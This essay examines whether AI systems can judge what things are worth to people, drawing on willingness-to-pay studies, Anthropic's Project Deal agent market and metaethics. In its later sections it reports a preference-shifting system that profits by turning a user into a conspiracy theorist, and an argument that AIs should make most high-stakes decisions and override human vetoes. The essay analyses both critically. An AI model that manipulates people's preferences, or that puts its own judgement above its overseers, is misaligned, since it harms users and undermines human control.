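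The wording of the descriptions also changed the models' valuations. Adding a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets roughly doubled the value of the view for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Removing the details of what club access included nearly halved its value. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. Some of the change may be reasonable, though, because a club is worth more to a guest who knows that it serves breakfast. A cleaner test would change the style of the description without adding any facts.

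### Simulated consumers

Companies have begun to survey language models instead of people. In *Using LLMs for Market Research* (2023, last revised April 2026), Brand, Israeli and Ngwe report that models' willingness-to-pay figures are sometimes comparable to human ones but often inaccurate, and sometimes have the wrong sign. They recommend using models to supplement studies of people, not to replace them.

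In experiments described in the October 2024 version of their paper, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) surveyed about 300 Americans per study and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer similar questions as a shopper. People would pay $2.60 to $2.90 for fluoride in toothpaste, while the model's answers implied $8.20 to $9.30. Its answers also implied a higher value for pancake-flavoured toothpaste than for mint, though people wanted the pancake flavour to be about $7 cheaper than mint.

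Further training on the answers about ordinary toothpaste lowered the model's figure for the pancake flavour to −$2.40, which at least had the right sign. Similar training on laptops corrected the model's figure for a new feature, a built-in projector, but made most of its valuations of tablets worse. GPT-4o's figure for the projector was close to the human one without extra training.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly at estimating how valuations differ between groups of people. Americans with incomes below $50,000 and above $150,000 put almost the same value on each extra gigabyte of laptop memory, $17.80 and $19.40. The model's estimates were −$4.40 and $99.60. It seems to have exaggerated the effect of being rich, much as the newest models did with clean water.

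A model can get the average right and still be wrong about every person. If half of a city's tenants would pay $150 for quiet and half would pay $50, this is true of a model that gives $100 for everybody. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error. A simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of people, such as too many heavy sleepers, or it may give the wrong answers for people of a given kind. Researchers can correct the mix by giving some simulated people more weight, but this doesn't correct the answers. To find out whether the answers are right, they have to ask real people the same question. Even then, a correction can make the results worse for some groups. Tigre and Souto cite one that adjusted the results for a whole population and made the error for women 58.5 per cent larger.

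Some newer models do better at predicting typical preferences. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked both Americans and GPT-5.4 which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, length of life and working conditions, among other things. The main analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers tested the model before publishing the human results, so those results couldn't have been in its training data.

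GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because people's preferences differ. If 70 per cent of people prefer one of two lives, two people picked at random agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), while a program that always names the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to separate GPT-5.4's accuracy from noise and differences in taste, and estimated that it identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

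Its valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work were within 50 per cent of the human ones. This is impressive for trade-offs nobody had published, but it wouldn't settle Maya's decision. A figure within 50 per cent of $146 could be anywhere between $73 and $219, and the extra $200 for the flat falls inside that range. Her preference may also differ from the majority's. In the example with the 70 per cent majority, the program is wrong about three people in ten.

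All these studies treat people's choices as the standard, which makes most sense if worth depends on actual preferences. Someone who thinks worth depends on informed preferences, or is independent of preferences, can use them only as evidence of it. For example, the students' social security numbers affected their bids for keyboards, so a model that matched those bids perfectly would reproduce that effect too.

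### The price of an hour

Economists have measured what people will pay to save time more often than what they will pay for most other things without a market price. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank driving routes that differed in time, cost and whether there were trucks on the road, while playing travellers of various ages, incomes and educations. On average, it valued travel time about as highly as people do. But its valuations varied less with income than people's do, whereas those of the models asked about water and laptops varied more. Because these errors go in opposite directions, a single correction for income wouldn't work for all models.

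Several older models gave inconsistent answers about waiting. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six of them to accept or refuse money on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience. For a 60-minute wait, Gemini 2.0 Flash would accept €0.20, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet required €11.09. Llama 3.3 70B would accept €0.96 when asked in English but refused even €1,000 when asked in Chinese. Every model also rejected or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, such as an offer of €1,000 for a wait of zero minutes. Some explained that the offer looked suspicious. That could be a sensible reply to a stranger, but the researchers were then no longer measuring the value of time, so the question lacked content validity.

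*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five more recent models to make a similar choice for users in 193 countries, with offers between $1 and $25 for an hour's delay. Averaged over the models, the lowest acceptable offer was $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. The models disagreed widely, and rewording the question led Mistral Large 3 to give $25 for every country. Differences in average income between countries accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in DeepSeek V4 Pro's and GLM-5.2's answers.

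He and colleagues don't treat income, or anything else they compared the answers with, as the correct standard, and they take no position on whether the differences are fair. If an hour's worth is the least a person would take to give it up, lower figures for poorer countries may well be accurate. But as with Maya's and Omar's WTP for quiet, a smaller sum doesn't show that the delay harms a user in a poor country less than one in a rich country. To find that out, we would have to ask what each could have done with the hour.

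## What each view implies for letting machines judge worth

Suppose Maya's assistant can write to landlords and sign a lease in her name. It could then do three different jobs. It could predict what rent she would accept, so that she sees only flats she would consider. It could advise her on what she would want if she knew about the lorries. Or it could decide that the courtyard flat would do her enough good to justify the rent, and move her there.

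A prediction is right if it matches what Maya does, a test everyone in the philosophical dispute can accept. Advice can be right even if she ignores it. If the assistant tells her that the quiet is worth $300 a month, her continued refusal to pay more than $146 doesn't prove it wrong. To make a decision, the assistant needs both a correct valuation and authority from someone to act on it.

| What fixes worth | What the machine should aim at | What counts as an error | What could reveal the error | Could the machine know better than Maya? |
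|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual preferences | The trades she would make | Paying more than she would, or refusing a trade she would accept | Her choices with real money, however anyone asks | Only by predicting her choices better than she can |
| Her informed preferences | What she would want for herself if she knew the facts and her aims fitted together | Advice that relies on a false belief or on someone else's aims | Regret that lasts once she knows the facts | Yes, about the facts and about what follows from her own aims |
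| Something independent of her preferences | Whatever makes her life go best | Choosing something that does her less good than an alternative | Her sleep, health and friendships, plus arguments about how much each matters | Yes, even about what matters |
| Nothing, because valuing expresses an attitude | A stance that the people relying on it can endorse | A valuation that the person judging it rejects | False beliefs and inconsistencies, but nothing that settles every disagreement | Yes about the facts, but calling it a better judge of value is itself a value judgement |

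Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, divide the possible aims of AI systems into three kinds: following people's actual or informed preferences, following the result of a procedure such as a referendum, and following a value such as being beneficial to humans. Preferences are the easiest to work with, because social scientists know how to measure them and engineers know how to train machines on them, but this doesn't make them the right aim. Dale and Saad suggest that the right aim may depend on what the system can affect. An assistant that affects only its user can reasonably follow that user's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future shouldn't follow one person's whims.

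### A market run by agents

Consumer agents can already spend people's money. OpenAI, for example, offers paying subscribers agents that can browse the web and make purchases for them.

Such agents may not adapt to each person. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that three AI assistants recommended much the same brands to different groups of users. In at least half of the topics, each assistant's most frequently recommended brand appeared in its top five more than 80 per cent of the time. If worth depends on preferences, and preferences differ, an assistant that ignores the differences will be wrong about many of its users. Similar recommendations could still be right where one product, such as a particular laptop, suits nearly everybody.

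Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents trade for people without asking for approval. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they might buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then spent a week posting offers and haggling on the company's messaging system. Nobody could intervene, even during a bidding war. Afterwards, people brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

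In the market that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. When Anthropic asked participants if they would pay for a service like this, 46 per cent said yes.

Anthropic also ran three other markets with the same people, without carrying out the trades. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model, instead of Opus. People with Opus agents made about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which is a lot when the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku as the selling agent and $65 with Opus. Telling an agent to bargain hard made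 no clear difference.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. An average of 4 doesn't show that individual deals were fair, though, since deals unfair in opposite directions would cancel out.

Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. When they ranked everything their agents had bought and sold in each market, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. But we would also expect this split if six in ten people preferred Opus, so the sample is too small to show that the difference between the models didn't matter to them.

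### What would count as a mistake

On the actual-preference view, neither agent clearly misjudged what the bike was worth. Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $100. Then the sale makes them $70 better off in total, whatever the price. At $38 the seller gets $8 of the gain and the buyer gets $62, while at $65 they get $35 each. Haiku bargained badly for the seller, but it would have misjudged the bike's worth only if it had sold it for less than $30 or turned down an offer above $30 when no better one was coming.

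Another agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic concedes that a person probably wouldn't have done this, but found it uncanny how accurately the agent had worked out his taste. Jevons would have said that the agent knew how useful a snowboard was to him but not how useful a second one would be. If he wouldn't have paid the price for a second one, the purchase was a mistake on the actual-preference view, and asking him would have prevented it.

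An informed-preference theorist would ask what people would have wanted if they had known how every market turned out. The rankings are some evidence of this, because Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before they ranked them. Someone who ranked the Haiku results higher may have cared more about getting a particular book than about saving a few dollars, or may just not have added up the prices.

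A realist would want to know whether the trades did people any good, which ratings of fairness and satisfaction measure only indirectly. In one deal, an employee offered a colleague a free day with her dog. If companionship is good for people, that deal may have been one of the week's most valuable, although it added nothing to the $4,000.

For an expressivist, calling the second snowboard a mistake means disapproving of the purchase. If the owner decides he likes having one to lend to friends, an expressivist who sees nothing wrong with that can stop calling it a mistake, even though no fact about the purchase has changed.

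### Whether a machine could find the facts

If worth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, even a very intelligent machine might be unable to discover it, because there can be a fact about something without any way to detect it.

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare the machine a realist might hope for to a microscope that reveals moral facts people can't see for themselves. We can test an ordinary microscope on things we already know about, but we can test a moral one only by checking whether its answers fit our other values and our judgements about particular cases. If they don't fit, we have to decide, without the machine's help, whether to trust it or our own careful thinking.

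Part of this problem disappears when we ask what is good for one person. A sleep monitor can show that lorries wake Maya four times a night. But no instrument can measure how much her sleep matters compared with her friendship with a neighbour, and a machine that learned this from people's judgements would learn their biases too. Dale and Saad apply Street's evolutionary argument here. If natural selection has led our values away from the truth, a machine that copies them will copy the error. Telling it to pursue whatever is truly good may not help, since our reasons for giving that instruction are value judgements too. Dale and Saad don't endorse this extreme version of the argument, and point out that milder versions would let us correct some of our values.

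Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, contrasts value judgements with chess. Because chess has fixed rules, players can be sure that a program is better than they are, and so can safely learn from it. Nothing similar shows that a machine is better at judging value, and Prewitt concludes that attempts to measure this ability will never tell us anything worth taking seriously. This conclusion is too strong for Maya's question, because coherence tests can at least expose an adviser that recommends paying any price at all. But it is right about two coherent advisers who disagree only about how much sleep matters.

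Anti-realism doesn't imply that any valuation is as good as any other, though some people infer that it does. An assistant that says Maya would pay at most $20 for quiet is wrong on any of these views, and one that overlooks the lorries will probably be wrong about what she would want if she were informed. But anti-realists can't say that a machine has discovered what matters to Maya's life if she would still disagree after learning all the facts and thinking them through.

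### The microscope and the food critic

In a later paper, *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, Klincewicz and Frank (2018) argue that realism is the riskier assumption for engineers who want to build a machine that gives moral advice. Engineers who assume that there are moral facts will try to build a machine that finds them, but there is no agreed method for doing so. The machine might give the wrong answer about which patient should get a liver transplant, and people might follow it because they think it knows better. When it recommends something surprising, they won't be able to tell whether the recommendation is a moral discovery or the result of a fault in the machine.

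Klincewicz and Frank compare an adviser built on anti-realist assumptions to an automated food critic. The critic gives sophisticated opinions, but diners can ignore them because their own taste is what counts. Such an adviser is therefore less dangerous, but Klincewicz and Frank doubt it would be worth building. Its designers would have to give it some starting values, probably those of their own time and place, so it would mostly persuade people of what they already believed.

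The argument that realism is riskier is only partly convincing, because the danger depends on how much people trust the machine. A hospital that always obeyed an anti-realist machine would be no safer than one that always obeyed a realist machine. Klincewicz and Frank themselves imagine medical boards and politicians acting on a biased anti-realist machine's advice.

Their doubts about the anti-realist adviser are weaker still when the question is what something is worth to one person. They allow in a footnote that such a machine could supply relevant facts, and facts are most of what Maya lacks. They also think that anti-realists can hardly distinguish a moral judgement from a bias. One of their examples is an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most participants would rather save 200 people for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But when the experimenters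 describe the same options as 400 people certainly dying and a one-in-three chance that nobody will, most prefer to take the chance. An anti-realist who thinks that value depends on informed and coherent preferences can still call this a bias, since most people who notice that the options are the same will want to give the same answer both times. A machine that pointed this out would be useful even if it didn't detect any independent facts about value.

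### The case for handing over decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, not just advise on them. The essay gives three main reasons: people could build machines to be more virtuous than evolution made us, the machines would be more intelligent, and they could act fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to systems that had shown they were aligned with the goals people intended, good at philosophy, and still willing to revise their values. The systems would also need a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company.

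The proposal tries to avoid having to settle the dispute about realism first. Under it, the machines should pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is. Otherwise, they should act on a compromise between the moral views people would hold after ideal reflection, with each view getting votes in proportion to its support. We would ask the machines which case we are in once we were confident enough that they were good at philosophy.

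That assurance is hard to get. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether the machines are better than the best humans, and leaves the details to a sequel. Philosophers can recognise when an argument is better than their own. But if a machine reaches a conclusion that most of them reject, they face the same choice as the users of the moral microscope.

Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wise machine to an amateur's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works when the goal is fixed, as in chess, where the amateur's wishes don't affect what counts as winning. But if the value of quiet depends on Maya's attitudes, her considered refusal to move may help make moving wrong for her. A realist can accept more of the comparison, though not all of it if autonomy is itself good for people.

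The essay is mainly about humanity's future rather than decisions about individual people's housing. One compromise it suggests would leave humans in control of the solar system and let machines direct the rest of the universe, so Maya could presumably keep her lease. Many people would still object to losing their say over the larger questions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that machines would be more likely to protect the enormous number of digital minds that may exist one day. Voters can remove their representatives, though. The essay recommends making an early handover reversible, but it expects machines to eventually make nearly all the important decisions.

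### Valuations that change preferences

An assistant can also become accurate by changing the person it is measuring. Suppose Maya would pay $146 for quiet, and the assistant tells her it is worth $300 to her. As a prediction of what she would pay, that is $154 too high. If she moves halfway towards the assistant's figure, the error falls to $77, and if she adopts the figure, the error disappears. Prewitt warns that this could happen across a whole society. If enough people defer to machines, the machines will seem to get much better at judging value even though only the people have changed.

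Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, showed people recommendations for digital songs that looked personalised but were random, and these changed how much people would pay. The effect also occurred when people had to listen to part of each song just before pricing it. Like the volunteers who heard the unpleasant noise, they were influenced by an irrelevant number even though they had direct experience of what they were valuing.

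Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what this means for machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0 and the system adds up his scores as he gives them, then three rounds of conspiracy theories come to

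−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so the system does best by converting him. If it used only his original scores, it would leave him alone. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist to begin with, that rule would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count.

| Preferences the machine tries to satisfy | Main problem |
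|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The machine gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she starts with | It may hold her to aims she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have developed without the machine | It can't help her to develop better ones |
| Those she has at each moment, as long as the machine doesn't alter how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
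| Those she has right now, ignoring the future | It plans badly, and can still manipulate her for a quick gain |
| One privileged set, such as her informed preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| All those she might come to have, with a veto for each over anything worse than having no machine | It may be able to do nothing at all |

These rules show that the actual-preference view is incomplete. Under that view, the machine should satisfy Bob's preferences, but the view doesn't specify whether those are his preferences before or after he adopts the conspiracy theories. Informed-preference theorists can say that Bob's new beliefs are false, and a realist can say that his life is going worse. Both are privileging one set of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers alone don't justify the choice. The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano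 lesson and comes to love playing.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. This would prevent the worst cases without requiring anyone to decide which preferences are best. But if Maya learns about the lorries and doubles the value she puts on quiet, her preferences shift a long way in a single conversation, and for a good reason. To make an exception for her, we need a view about which influences are good.

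Ordinary conversations with AI systems seem to influence people's priorities, at least briefly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read fixed considerations that the same models had written. The researchers had told the models not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. Participants who had a conversation still gave more weight to personal aims, relative to social ones, than those who only read. The effect was modest, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and had almost vanished by the next task. But even a brief shift could affect whether Maya takes the flat or leaves it to the couple with a newborn, if she signs the lease during the conversation.

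Other changes may last longer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and then assigned them a partner at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. These people may have learned that AI support was better than they expected, which an informed-preference theorist would welcome. Or they may have been losing interest in friendships that were good for them. We can't tell which by measuring their preferences.

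Not all preferences change so easily. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent by 2025, but 92 per cent of participants agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. This is reassuring, although people may be inclined to agree with something they know they wrote.

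### What people lose by deferring

Even if the assistant is right that quiet is worth $300 to Maya and hasn't manipulated her, she might lose something by accepting that figure without checking it.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses a person who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. Nobody minds if he trusts a friend about whether animals can suffer, but many philosophers find it odd if he trusts her verdict on whether eating them is wrong. Hills argues that this is because a bare verdict can give him knowledge but not understanding. Understanding why something is wrong means having abilities such as explaining the reasons in your own words and working out what they imply in similar cases. Likewise, Maya might know that the courtyard is worth $300 to her but have no idea what to think about a flat opposite a school, where the noise stops at four in the afternoon.

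The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies that relying on someone's word can be less than ideal without being bad. Hills accepts that some people should defer, including children and adults who have good reason to distrust their own judgement. She borrows the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks Peter should believe the women who point it out to him. Deferring might also help someone like Peter develop better judgement later.

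Most of this debate is about morality, but Covaci (2019) extends the worry to people who defer to others about what is good for themselves. How much Maya loses by deferring presumably depends on the question. Few people need a deep understanding of why one flat suits them better than another, but someone who married on an assistant's recommendation, without seeing the reasons for it, would be missing something important. An assistant can avoid much of the problem by explaining its reasons, as long as Maya thinks about them.

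Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents our unease about moral deference as a problem for realists. If there are moral facts, it is puzzling that deferring to a moral expert seems wrong when deferring to a doctor does not. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that the unease comes from deferring to somebody who is no better placed to know than we are. If so, a realist can say that Maya should feel no unease about trusting a machine that knows more than she does about her own good. She would still need some way to tell that the machine knows more.

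### Returning hard choices to people

Even a machine that Maya had good reason to trust might have no right to decide for her. Medical ethicists discuss a similar question about doctors, who usually defer to their patients' preferences. *Deference, beneficence and the good life* argues that two common justifications for deferring, respect for the patient's autonomy and concern for the patient's good, work well only in combination. If only the patient's good mattered, there would be no reason to defer once a machine knew better than the patient what was good for him. Respect for autonomy would still be a reason to let him choose.

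Ruth Chang thinks machines should recognise hard choices, in which the options are on a par, and return them to a person. If the machine picks an option itself, the person loses the chance to commit to one.

Asking takes time, and if the agents in Project Deal had checked every decision with their users, they would have saved those users little effort. A sensible agent could ask only when a choice was expensive, unusual or hard to reverse, which would cover Maya's lease and perhaps the second snowboard.

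The machine also has to distinguish hard choices from cases of missing information. If Maya sometimes accepts a flat at $150 extra and sometimes refuses, the two options may be on a par, or she may not know how badly she sleeps. In the second case, the assistant should tell her about the lorries before handing the choice back to her.

A user may also return the choice to the assistant by asking what it would do. Any figure it mentions could then anchor her judgment, so it would do better to describe the nights she would sleep through and the evenings out she would give up, and let her compare them.

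Bentham's Bulldog objects to human vetoes because people will overrule better decisions with worse ones. This objection has little force if two options really are on a par. Neither option is worse, so Maya can't make a mistake for the machine to prevent.
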